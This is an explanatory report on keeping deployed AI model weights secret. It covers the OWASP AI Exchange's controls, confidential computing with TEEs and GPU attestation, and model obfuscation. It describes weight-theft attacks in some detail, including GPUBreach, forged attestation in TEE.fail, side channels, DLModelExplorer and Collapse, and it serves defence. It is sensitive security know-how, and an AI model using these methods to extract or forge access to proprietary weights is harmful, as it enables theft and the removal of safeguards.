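# Protecting deployed model weights from theft: the OWASP AI Exchange controls on runtime confidentiality, confidential computing and obfuscation

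## What does the OWASP AI Exchange recommend for keeping a deployed model's weights secret?

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The model consists of these weights and its architecture, which fixes how the numbers combine. Anyone who has both can run the model on an input to get an output, which is called inference. Training can cost many millions of dollars, but it produces a file that is easy to copy. A language model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. It is hard for a company to sell the use of a model while keeping the model secret, because the company has to load it onto machines, often rented from someone else, and run it all day.

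The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to AI security. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications. According to the guide's *AI Security Overview*, Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group, founded the project in 2022. He is still its lead editor and runs it with Aruneesh Salhotra and Behnaz Karimi. The author group has more than 170 members, outsiders can propose changes, and anyone may reuse the text without credit. Much of the project's influence comes through formal standards. Under a liaison arrangement, it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on AI security, and another 70 to prEN 18282, the draft European security standard for the EU's AI Act. It also contributes to ISO/IEC 27091, on AI privacy. The guide is 383 pages long, according to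 its home page, but the three entries most directly about keeping weights secret total roughly 250 words.

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or crossing a network, but it does little during inference, because the processor needs the actual numbers to calculate with. The weights normally sit decrypted in memory, where an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to prevent this. In a TEE, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes it, a memory encryption engine encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The protection should hold even if an attacker controls the operating system. Processing data this way is called confidential computing.

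### The threat: a direct runtime model leak

The OWASP AI Exchange calls the theft of weights from a live system "direct runtime model leak". The definition in its *Runtime conventional security threats* covers an attacker who breaks into the production environment and takes the parameters from executables, memory, or anywhere else the system stores or transfers them. It also covers side channels, which leak information through response times, power use or electromagnetic emissions instead of through the output. A side channel usually reveals less than the whole model. It may reveal the model's structure, the type of data it processes, or some of its parameter values, which an attacker can use in a further attack or to build a replica.

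The guide treats two other kinds of model theft separately, because it sorts threats by where the attack happens rather than by what the victim loses. An early version of the OWASP AI Exchange gave the examples of a thief breaking into the network and reading the parameters from a file, finding them in a data scientist's version management system, or reverse-engineering the model by using it. These attacks do similar harm but require largely different defences.

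| The Exchange's name | Where the attacker works | What the attacker gets | Main specific controls listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct runtime model leak | The live system | An exact copy, or partial details through a side channel | RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY, MODEL OBFUSCATION, MODEL WATERMARKING |
| Direct development-time model leak | The engineering environment and its supply chain | An exact copy | DEV SECURITY, SEGREGATE DATA, CONF COMPUTE, SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE |
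| Model exfiltration (copying through queries) | The model's inputs and outputs | An imitation trained on collected answers | MONITOR USE, RATE LIMIT, MODEL ACCESS CONTROL, MODEL WATERMARKING |

(Watermarking embeds a hidden marker so that an owner can later prove that a suspicious model is a copy. It doesn't prevent the theft.)

The OWASP AI Exchange gives two reasons to keep a model's weights secret. The first is intellectual property, since a competitor with the weights gets the product without paying for the training. The second is that a stolen copy lets attackers develop attacks in private. Many attacks on AI systems take a lot of trial and error to find, for example, a small change to an input that makes a classifier err (evasion), a piece of text that hijacks a language model's behaviour (prompt injection), or questions that draw out training data. Someone who tries thousands of variants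 against a live service runs into rate limits, access controls and detection, none of which apply to a stolen copy. The attacker can experiment on the copy for as long as it takes, then use the finished attack just once on the real system.

An exact copy of a model is more useful for preparing attacks than an imitation. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* explains that an imitation built by querying the model serves mainly for rehearsing evasion, because other attacks need a much more detailed copy than querying can usually produce.

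The same page gives a third reason for concern that is missing from the runtime-leak entry. Copying can strip a model of its protections against producing harmful content, a point the Exchange attributes to a February 2026 statement by Anthropic. The Exchange raises this only under copying through queries, which is odd because a thief who has the actual weights can retrain them and is at least as able to remove the safeguards. This is probably because the Exchange is written for firms protecting a product, rather than for laboratories worried about how their models could be misused.

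The threat of theft does not apply to a model whose weights are already public. A firm that privately fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on its own data) still has weights that could be stolen, and the OWASP AI Exchange's questionnaire for identifying threats covers fine-tuning as well as training.

In *GPUBreach*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, Lin, Yan and colleagues showed how such a leak can happen by attacking a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Their attack program had no special privileges and needed only to share the chip with the victim. It exploited Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy access to one row of cells flips bits in the next, and could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. In tests on language models from four families, each with about 16 gigabytes of weights,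 a complete copy took about a minute and a half. They could also tell from the statistics of the stolen weights which base model a fine-tuned model came from. They left recovering a working model from the copied memory to later research.

Lin and colleagues showed the full attack on only one type of GPU, the RTX A6000, with error-correcting memory switched off. They found two cloud providers renting out such cards with error correction off by default, presumably because it slows the card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. Switching it on blocks the attack as they ran it, but they expect that a stronger version that flips several bits at once could get through. Larger server GPUs mostly use a different kind of memory, on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer when they wrote. They list the effect of the GPU's confidential computing mode as unknown. Encrypting every stored file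 and locking down every account would not have stopped the theft, because the attacker read the weights from memory while the model was running.

### What the three entries contain

RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY is the longest of the three entries and the one that most directly answers the threat. In it the OWASP AI Exchange starts with conventional security: restrict access to the stored parameters, encrypt them, and follow the guide's general advice on secure development. On its own, that would not have stopped the attack in *GPUBreach*. The entry then moves from storage to the running system and recommends a TEE, which it rates as potentially "highly effective" at isolating the model. It extends this to hardware side channels and names DeepSniffer, an attack that infers a neural network's architecture from traces of the hardware's activity. (Researchers have broken several TEEs through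 side channels, so the rating needs qualifying.)

The Exchange also suggests masking and shielding, citing one paper for each. It uses "masking" to mean adding random delays or noise during inference, so that response times reveal less about what the model is doing. Shielding means using physical barriers to keep electromagnetic or acoustic signals from escaping. The Exchange says only that these techniques "can help" or "could help", and doesn't specify how much noise is enough or how much it slows the model. Shielding is relevant only if an attacker can get a sensor close to the machine, which is a realistic risk for a model inside a camera or a car but less likely in a guarded data centre.

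The OWASP AI Exchange still covers MODEL OBFUSCATION in only one sentence and a link. It recommends storing the model in a confusing form, with as little technical information as possible, so that an attacker who gets past access control and reaches the storage has trouble extracting or understanding the model. The link is to a paper on ModelObfuscator, a tool that disguises models shipped inside mobile apps. The early version of the Exchange gave obfuscation more prominence, listing it with the defences against indirect prompt injection among the few "completely new" application security controls that AI had made necessary.

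The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* classes CONF COMPUTE, short for confidential compute, as a development-time control. Its name makes it the entry most likely to mislead readers who want to protect a running model with a TEE. The control is meant to "hide training data and model parameters from model engineers", including while the data are in use. The adversary is an insider at the developer, or someone who has taken over an insider's account. The entry recommends that the owner use whatever features the data science environment offers for this, "if available and possible". It mentions neither TEEs nor attestation, the signed hardware report that lets a remote party check what is running inside one. The Exchange lists CONF COMPUTE against data theft, model theft and model tampering during development, but not against the direct runtime model leak. Its advice on TEEs for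 a deployed model is under RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY, where it is easy to miss.

The OWASP AI Exchange is inconsistent about where it places CONF COMPUTE. Its summary of essentials puts the control in the runtime group, with RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY and MODEL OBFUSCATION. That makes technical sense, because the same hardware can hide weights from a model engineer during training and from a cloud administrator during inference. But it doesn't match the category given in the control's own entry or the list of controls under the runtime threat.

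### What the entries leave out

None of the three entries distinguishes between attackers, though a measure that stops a curious employee may not slow a national intelligence service at all. The Exchange tells readers to weigh an attacker's motive, skills and budget in its general chapter on risk analysis, but it never connects this advice to the three controls. Readers therefore can't learn which controls would be adequate against which attackers.

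The entries also give no implementation steps, cost figures or statement of limitations. An engineer who accepts the advice to use a TEE still has to work out which processors support one, whether the protected area includes the GPU, who checks the attestation, and who holds the key that decrypts the weights.

Other controls in the guide, such as MONITOR USE and DATA QUALITY CONTROL, run to many paragraphs, with separate headings for objective, applicability, implementation, risk reduction and limitations. The OWASP AI Exchange explains uneven depth in general by saying that it concentrates on controls specific to AI and leaves conventional ones to other sources, adding only what is particular to AI. Its example is that a TEE can protect model parameters. This reasonably justifies the short text on access control and encryption. It is a weaker justification for MODEL OBFUSCATION, which the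 project once presented as completely new and which still gets only one sentence and a link.

The entry for CONF COMPUTE, the control on confidential computing, has also not changed since May 2024, except that its name was then spelled CONFCOMPUTE. A copy of the OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* from that month has the same one-sentence description and the same note that ISO/IEC standards do not cover the subject yet. Over the same period, the contributors rebuilt other parts of the page, including DATA QUALITY CONTROL, which was a few short paragraphs in 2024.

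### Where the formal standards stand

The Exchange helped to write an international standard, ISO/IEC 27090. Its first edition appeared in October 2026, four years after work began, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide to the standard from the firm IsecT. The standard covers at least a dozen threats to AI systems, including model stealing, and spends about a page on each, describing the attack, its consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. That is probably too short to supply the engineering detail that the Exchange omits. The guide criticises the standard for largely disregarding insiders at the organisations that develop and use AI, the people CONF COMPUTE is supposed to shut out.

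The same ISO/IEC working group is developing a standard for confidential computing, ISO/IEC 25093. Part 1 was registered as a draft international standard on 8 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 25093-1*, 2026). Germany's institute lists a June edition of the draft, open for public comment until 3 September (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 25093-1*, 2026). The note under CONF COMPUTE was therefore still accurate in mid-2026, but may not be for much longer. Part 1 covers only "overview and concepts". It should give the field a common vocabulary, but engineers will probably need another source for how to load a model's weights into a TEE and whom to trust with the key.

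## How does confidential computing protect weights in use, and how has it been defeated?

A company that runs its model on a rented server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU has to get the weights into the GPU without letting the server's operator read them on the way. Two documents explain how to do this in far more detail than the OWASP AI Exchange. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers proprietary models that run on infrastructure the model's owner doesn't control. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design guide by the AI company Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

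### From an encrypted file to a running model

The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weight file and puts the key in a key management system, a service that stores keys and controls who may use them. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who copies it gets nothing usable unless someone later steals the key or breaks the encryption.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the operator never holds. (Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.) This stops an administrator from reading the memory. During start-up the hardware also records a fingerprint of the software it loads, so tampering becomes visible.
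3. The GPU starts in its confidential mode, agrees on session keys with the driver inside the virtual machine, and blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory. It signs a report on its own firmware and settings, which guards against a fake or altered GPU.
4. A verifier checks the signatures on the processor's and the GPU's reports and compares the fingerprints with expected values. If everything matches, the key management system releases the key. It first encrypts the key with a one-time public key from the virtual machine's signed report, so that nobody who intercepts the reply can use it.
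5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a session key, and leaves them in a shared buffer for the GPU to collect. Anyone tapping the connection between the two chips sees only encrypted data. The GPU decrypts the weights into its protected memory and can begin inference.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, traces how an NVIDIA H100 GPU proves its identity. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, then signs a report containing 64 measurement records. The verifier follows a chain of certificates back to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA's servers that the certificates are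 still valid and gets the expected measurements from them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of joining an accelerator, such as a GPU, to a TEE. In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE. The key can go straight to the accelerator, with the main processor passing on data it can't read, or the weights can go through a TEE on the main processor first, as in the procedure above. The second is for accelerators without their own TEE. The server attaches the accelerator to the processor's TEE and blocks other programs from accessing it, but the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight".

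If the key is sent straight to the accelerator, a break-in to the main processor's TEE would not by itself expose the weights. However, Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection can therefore undo NVIDIA's as well.

### Whom the owner still has to trust

In NVIDIA's threat model, the operator should never see the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory. The operator can still switch the server off at any time, so the owner relies on the operator to keep the service running. NVIDIA also lists threats the design does not protect against, including vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels and physical attack.

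The key-release administrator is an especially attractive target, because an attacker who controls the release policy doesn't need to defeat the TEE. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the file. The owner can avoid this by running a key management system on its own machine, but building it securely and checking attestation reports correctly is difficult. The owner can also run the system inside the TEE so that the key never leaves, though some current TEEs have no permanent storage for it. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system offline except when a server needs the key.

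The owner must also trust the program inside the TEE, which handles the decrypted weights and could leak them. Reviewing its source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles the program could add code that isn't in the source. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and checks that the results are identical. The owner also has to remove old versions from the release policy. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, pass attestation, and use the flaw to steal the weights.

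### What it costs

Confidential computing used to have a reputation for being slow, but the best recent figures show little slowdown for inference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested each workload with confidential mode on and off, using a server with eight B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in a low number. They note that NVIDIA reports a similar result, but NVIDIA sells the hardware. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), cites a loss of under 7% for a Llama model with eight billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

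The GPU's arithmetic is about as fast as before. The loss comes from communication, and Asad and Grunseid trace it to two places:

- Every instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which raises the cost of sending one from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. Their test program needed about 181 instructions for each step of text generation. Sending them one by one made a step 2.4 times slower in confidential mode, while bundling them into a single package cut the penalty to 4%.
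- GPUs that share a model exchange data over encrypted links. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, because more GPUs meant more traffic between them.

Badly configured software can lose 30–40%, mostly from the first of these overheads. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%, all of it from the second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time attestation takes or the overhead of spreading a model over several servers, which matters for the largest models. They also assumed the system was secure.

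### Weak points in the GPU's design

Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues disagree, at least about the older H100. They write that data in its memory must be in plaintext for the GPU to compute with them. Their account is more convincing because they examined the mechanism rather than its speed. If they are right, the weights are protected only by the firewall that keeps the rest of the server out and by the difficulty of physically probing memory chips that share a package with the processor.

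Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read every control register of the GPU from the host, the part of the server that the operator controls. Turning on confidential mode cut the share of fields that returned a value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. NVIDIA has not published what most of the fields that are still readable do.

Gu and colleagues also found leaks in the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU and its driver encrypt the contents of their commands but leave most of the metadata in plaintext, so a hostile operator could follow the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop them. The duration of a memory transfer can also reveal something about its size. They could not assess the data path belonging to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, because much of its software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. They did not obtain a model's weights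 through any of these leaks, and the more serious problem may be that outsiders can't check much of the system.

Confidential mode would probably make an attack like *GPUBreach* harder to start, because the attacker in that experiment ran a program on the victim's GPU. Gu and colleagues assigned their GPU to a single confidential virtual machine, so an attacker would first have to break into that machine.

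### TEE.fail: forging the attestation report

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on attestation. They built an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but theirs cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. It was the first to work on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory.

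The interposer captures only encrypted data, but server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who can link a ciphertext to a known value will recognise that value whenever it reappears at that address. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's older TEE for personal computers avoided this weakness because its encryption changed with every write. Intel dropped this protection when it raised the limit on TEE-protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

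Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key that signs an Intel machine's attestation reports. To produce a signature, the processor takes a secret random number and works through it a few bits at a time, looking up each piece in a table in memory. The researchers built a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries and matched each lookup against it to recover the random number. That number and a single finished signature were enough to calculate the signing key. The machine had every security update, and Intel's attestation service rated it fully trusted.

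With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a false report for any software on any computer. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a chatbot interface that passed NVIDIA's checks with no TEE protecting it. A feature in AMD's newest processors hides encrypted memory from a hostile operator's software, but not from a device on the bus. The researchers extracted signing keys on these processors too, from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

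The design of key release implies that an attacker could use a forged report to steal a model's weights, though Chuang and colleagues do not report doing this. The attacker would write the fingerprints of the approved software into a false report, together with their own one-time public key. Because the signature would be valid and the fingerprints would match the expected values, the key management system would encrypt the weight key with the attacker's public key and send it. The attacker could then decrypt the company's weight file on any computer. They would still need the encrypted file and a connection to the key management system, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume in their threat model that an attacker may control the storage and the network.

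The attacker might not need physical access to the server that runs the model. If the release policy accepts any up-to-date Intel machine, a key stolen from a machine the attacker bought would work just as well. Guarding the data centre does not prevent this unless the policy also checks which machine is making the request.

### When the chipmakers' answer is good enough

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks are outside what their products promise to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6, which is in the server Asad and Grunseid benchmarked, as affected. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption through a software update, so the remedy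 is new hardware.

The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must install the interposer and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, take control of the operating system's kernel. A remote hacker can't install the interposer, and a cloud provider's ordinary staff would struggle to do it unnoticed. *TEE Anchor* makes the same point about guarded data centres in general. The chipmakers' answer is reasonable if the owner trusts the provider to guard the building and releases keys only to machines in it. Some operators of TEE-based services are already adding such checks, by verifying that a machine is in a secure cloud facility or by keeping a list of approved processors.

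The answer is inadequate when the adversary has physical access to the hardware. One use of confidential computing that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list is deploying a model on a customer's own premises without sharing it with the customer. A dishonest customer in that position has physical access, controls the operating system and can take as long as they like. A standard attestation report doesn't show any of this, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* advises judging a TEE's surroundings separately from its attestation.

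### Does a TEE stop side channels such as DeepSniffer?

The OWASP AI Exchange rates TEEs as potentially "highly effective." That rating is fair for an administrator who tries to read memory, but it is wrong, or at least badly overstated, for side channels, where NVIDIA's own list of exclusions contradicts it.

*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that recovers a model's architecture, but not its weights. The researchers trained a neural network to infer the order of a victim model's layers from how much data each GPU operation reads and writes and how long it takes. An attacker can pick up these signals from electromagnetic emissions. An attacker who taps the memory bus also sees the addresses in use, which reveal how the layers connect in more complex models. The recovered architecture helped the researchers fool an image classifier, with attack images succeeding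 75.9% of the time when built with it, compared with 14.6–25.5% when built with unrelated architectures.

Memory encryption hides the data but not the addresses, the volume of traffic or the timing. Hu and colleagues assumed that their attacker could not read the data, and they state that the attack works even on encrypted memory. Hiding the addresses requires oblivious RAM, a technique that can increase memory traffic tenfold and is impractical for GPUs. Adding fake reads and writes reduced the attack's accuracy only slightly.

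DeepSniffer would probably be harder to run against an H100, which has its memory inside the package. The GPU in the original experiment had separate memory chips on a bus that an attacker could tap. Gu and colleagues also expect encrypted connections between chips to make such snooping harder. But a GPU with both protections still emits radio waves, and *Peering Inside the Black Box* describes ModelSpy, an attack that reads a model's complete architecture from those emissions from several metres away, even through walls.

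These attacks are much less serious than direct theft, because an architecture can't be used to run a model without the weights. Some evidence suggests that side channels can expose weights too. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on custom AI chips that recovered both structure and weights from memory access patterns, even though the data was fully encrypted. Hu and colleagues argue that the attack's assumptions don't hold for GPUs, where much of the traffic never reaches the memory bus. A timeline of TEE flaws on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing ciphertexts.

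Researchers continue to find new ways for information to leak between customers who share a server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer on one GPU can time its own memory reads to learn about a language model on another. The delays revealed how long the model's answers were and often whether it had refused a request, but nothing about its weights. The attack needs steady traffic from the GPU to the server's memory, and it failed against a production system whose traffic came in bursts.

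The Exchange's other two suggestions, masking and shielding, also have problems. It describes masking as adding random delays or noise, but the paper it cites, Prouff and Rivain's *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks*, defines masking as splitting each secret value into random shares. In the simplest case, a processor picks a random number *r* and replaces the secret *x* with two shares, *r* and *x* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ is a bitwise addition that is reversed by adding the same value again. Either share alone looks random, so an attacker needs both to recover *x*. With *d* + 1 shares, the attacker needs all of them.

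Adding noise, sometimes called hiding, is a separate technique that strengthens masking. Prouff and Rivain prove that the information an attacker gains from one run is at most on the order of ω^−(*d*+1), where ω is the level of noise. Adding shares therefore helps a great deal if there is already enough noise. But the proof concerns block ciphers, a type of encryption algorithm, and assumes one component that leaks nothing. It does not show how long to delay a neural network's answers. Masking the network itself would probably take too much computation, because inference consists largely of multiplication, and the work needed to multiply two masked values grows with roughly the square of the number of shares.

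Unlike encryption, shielding addresses the emissions that ModelSpy exploits. *EMI Shielding for Use in Side-Channel Security* reviews candidate materials such as metal foams and conductive polymers, which manufacturers developed to make electronics reliable and meet interference standards, not to keep secrets. An owner relying on a shield would have to measure the emissions that still get through it, probably from outside the room as well, given ModelSpy's range.

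## How does model obfuscation work, and does it withstand attack?

Confidential computing needs suitable hardware, and a model inside a phone app often has to run without that hardware. Anyone who installs the app gets a copy of the model and can study it for as long as they like. The OWASP AI Exchange's MODEL OBFUSCATION entry addresses attackers who have already reached the stored model. An obfuscated model gives the same outputs as the original but should be hard to read or reuse.

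### Disguising the model file

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, the one paper that the entry cites, set out to protect models that run on TensorFlow Lite, a widely used software library for phones. An attacker can unpack an app with free tools, find the model file, and convert it into a format that exposes every layer and weight. ModelObfuscator rewrites the file and the library together, so that standard tools can't interpret the file but the altered library can still run it. It combines five techniques:

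- **Renaming** replaces each layer's name with a random string. "Conv2D", which reveals that a layer performs a two-dimensional convolution, becomes something like "Tozwyu".
- **Parameter encapsulation** moves the weights out of the model file and into the library's compiled code. A layer that computes σ(*WᵀX* + *b*), with *W* and *b* open to view, then appears only as an unknown function *g*(*X*).
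- **Structure obfuscation** writes false sizes for the layers' outputs.
- **Shortcut injection** adds connections between layers that the real model doesn't have.
- **Layer injection** adds fake layers.

The altered library skips the false information, so the model's outputs don't change. Zhou and colleagues tested ten mobile models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin cancer classifier from real Android apps, and found identical outputs on 1,000 random inputs. With 20 fake shortcuts and 20 fake layers, the models took about 1% more time and 20% more memory. Storage was a bigger drawback, because every renamed layer needs its own copy of the library code. The 183-megabyte library grew by between 9 and 126 megabytes. Smaller model files offset part of this growth, but the largest model, originally about 66 megabytes, still added a net 60 megabytes to its app.

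The researchers then tried five existing extraction tools, which worked on eight to ten of the unprotected models and none of the fully obfuscated ones. This was an easy test to pass because most of the tools only work on a standard format. Renaming alone defeated four of the five. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could still reverse-engineer the compiled library, but expected this to take "significant manual effort".

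### Reading the weights as the model runs

The same first author, Mingyi Zhou, later automated most of that effort. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an attack tool called DLModelExplorer, which recovered 98.76% of the weights from the same ten models in 5–20 minutes per model.

The attack works because the library needs the true weights to calculate with, wherever the app stores them. DLModelExplorer runs the model under an instrumentation tool, which lets an observer insert code into a running program, and proceeds as follows:

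1. It uses the random layer names to find the code for each layer. The names may be meaningless, but they have to match between the model file and the library or the model won't run.
2. It inserts a function that copies the weights at the moment the library loads them for a calculation.
3. It replaces each layer in turn with one that just passes on its input. If the result doesn't change, the layer was fake. This test classified 99.89% of layers correctly.
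4. It works out what each real layer does from the sizes of its inputs, outputs and weights, or by trying known operations until one gives the same output.

The researchers didn't test structure obfuscation or shortcut injection, which they considered the weakest of the five techniques because neither changes the calculation.

Their proposed repair, DynaMO, keeps the weights disguised during the calculation. It might multiply one layer's weights by 0.5 and a later layer's weights by 2. The values between the two layers are then half what they should be, but the final output is correct, and there is no separate recovery step to reveal the scaling. Non-linear operations between layers can break this arithmetic, so DynaMO adds layers where it can safely undo the scaling. Because the correct output depends on these added layers, an attacker can no longer identify them by checking whether the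 output stays the same.

DynaMO cut the share of weights that DLModelExplorer recovered to 52.52%, with almost no loss of speed. However, Zhou and colleagues tested it only against older extraction tools and their own attack, which they had designed before DynaMO. Their measure may also overstate the protection, because it counts a weight as stolen only if it matches the original almost exactly. The scaled weights produce the same answers as the originals, so a thief who wants a working copy could use them as they are. The thief would still have to work out what each layer does, and the attack identified only 57.60% of the layers when DynaMO was applied.

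Neither ModelObfuscator nor DynaMO ties a model to a particular phone or app, so a thief could presumably steal the model even more simply by copying the obfuscated file and its library and running them together, without understanding either. Obfuscation would still make it harder to retrain the model or study it for weaknesses.

### Splitting the work between a TEE and an ordinary GPU

A TEE can keep the secret needed to reverse the obfuscation hidden from the phone's owner. Many phones have a small TEE, but running a whole model inside it can be up to 50 times slower. A TEE-shielded partition instead runs a small part of the model in the TEE and the computationally heavy part on an unprotected processor. GPUs with built-in confidential computing remove much of the need for this, but they are expensive. An H100 cost about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer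 RTX 4090, according to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

Early partitions mostly kept a few important layers or weights in the TEE and assumed that the rest would be of little use to a thief. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption fails when the thief also has a public pre-trained model, which is where many private models start. The study attacked five designs and compared the accuracy of the attacker's copy, called a surrogate model, with a baseline in which the attacker sees only the model's answers (black-box access). Surrogates built from the exposed parts were 3.76–3.92 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 4.24 times when every weight was visible (white-box access). In an extended version of the study, Li and colleagues found that the worst partition gave almost no protection, with surrogates at 4.56 times the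 baseline, compared with 4.57 times for an unprotected model.

Zhang and colleagues blamed the practice of training a model on private data before dividing it, because traces of that data are then likely to be in every layer. Their alternative, TEESlice, divides the model before training. A public model runs unchanged on the GPU, and only small added slices, which run in the TEE, learn from the private data. Attackers gained nothing from the exposed part because it was already public. This is a convincing answer for a company that adapts a public model, but it doesn't help a company whose main asset is a large model it trained from scratch.

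### How a TEE disguises a matrix

Other researchers kept the private weights on the GPU but disguised them first. Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying an input *X* by a matrix of weights *W*. The TEE gives the GPU a disguised matrix, the GPU does the multiplication, and the TEE corrects the result.

For example, take the input (1, 1) and the matrix *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], whose columns are (1, 3) and (2, 4). The correct answer is (4, 6). To disguise *W*, the TEE multiplies the second column by 5, giving (10, 20), and then swaps the columns. The GPU receives [[10, 1], [20, 3]] and returns (30, 4). The TEE swaps the two numbers back, giving (4, 30), and divides the second by 5 to get (4, 6). The GPU never receives the original matrix or computes the correct answer.

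However, the disguise still reveals the original column's direction. The column (2, 4) became (10, 20), which is longer but points the same way because its second entry is still twice its first.

A better disguise would add a random number to every entry of *W*. The TEE would then have to subtract the effect of all those random numbers from the result, which takes as much work as the original multiplication and defeats the purpose of using the GPU. The disguise therefore has to be simple enough to undo cheaply, and most published schemes use one or more of four operations:

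| Operation on the matrix | Schemes that use it | What an attacker can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the columns | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak | Every column, in a different place |
| Multiply each column by a secret number | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak | The direction of every column |
| Change a small number of entries | NNSplitter, Magnitude | All the other entries |
| Add a pattern built from a few secret vectors (a low-rank mask) | LoRO, ArrowCloak | The part of each column that those vectors don't affect |

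### Collapse: one attack on many disguises

This classification comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. (The first author is Hanyi Zhou of Tsinghua University, not the Mingyi Zhou behind ModelObfuscator.) They proved that any efficient combination of the four operations, in whatever order, can be written as

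(*W* + *S* + *L*) *D* Π

where *S* changes a few entries, *L* is the low-rank mask, *D* scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Stacking more of these operations on top of one another therefore doesn't produce a new kind of disguise, and an attack on this one formula covers them all.

Their attack, Collapse, relies on the column directions that survive. Some schemes regularly change the secret values in the disguise, which gives the attacker several disguised versions of the same matrix. Against the full formula, Collapse works in three stages:

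1. **Line up the columns.** The attacker takes a group of columns from each of two versions and counts how many independent directions they contain together. The count is lower when the groups share original columns, so repeated tests reveal which column in one version corresponds to which in the other.
2. **Remove the low-rank mask.** With four aligned versions, the attacker can identify the few directions that the masks affect and subtract the masks.
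3. **Compare with the public model.** Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so each recovered column points in nearly the same direction as its counterpart in the public base model. Matching them undoes the shuffle, and comparing their lengths gives an estimate of the scaling. The attacker fills in entries that look altered from the public model, then trains the result briefly on a small set of examples.

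Collapse's surrogates reached an average of 1.45 times the black-box baseline, against 1.46 with full white-box access. Their accuracy was just over 90%, compared with 63% for the baseline and 91% with the real weights. Results were similar for ArrowCloak, TSQP, LoRO and two other schemes, and slightly lower, at 1.44, for all four operations combined. The disguises did stop a naive attacker, since training a surrogate directly from the disguised weights gave about 40% accuracy, which is worse than ignoring them and starting from the public model.

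Although changing a secret key often is normally good practice, Zhou and colleagues warn that here it can make the weights easier to recover, because each change gives the attacker another version to compare in the first stage.

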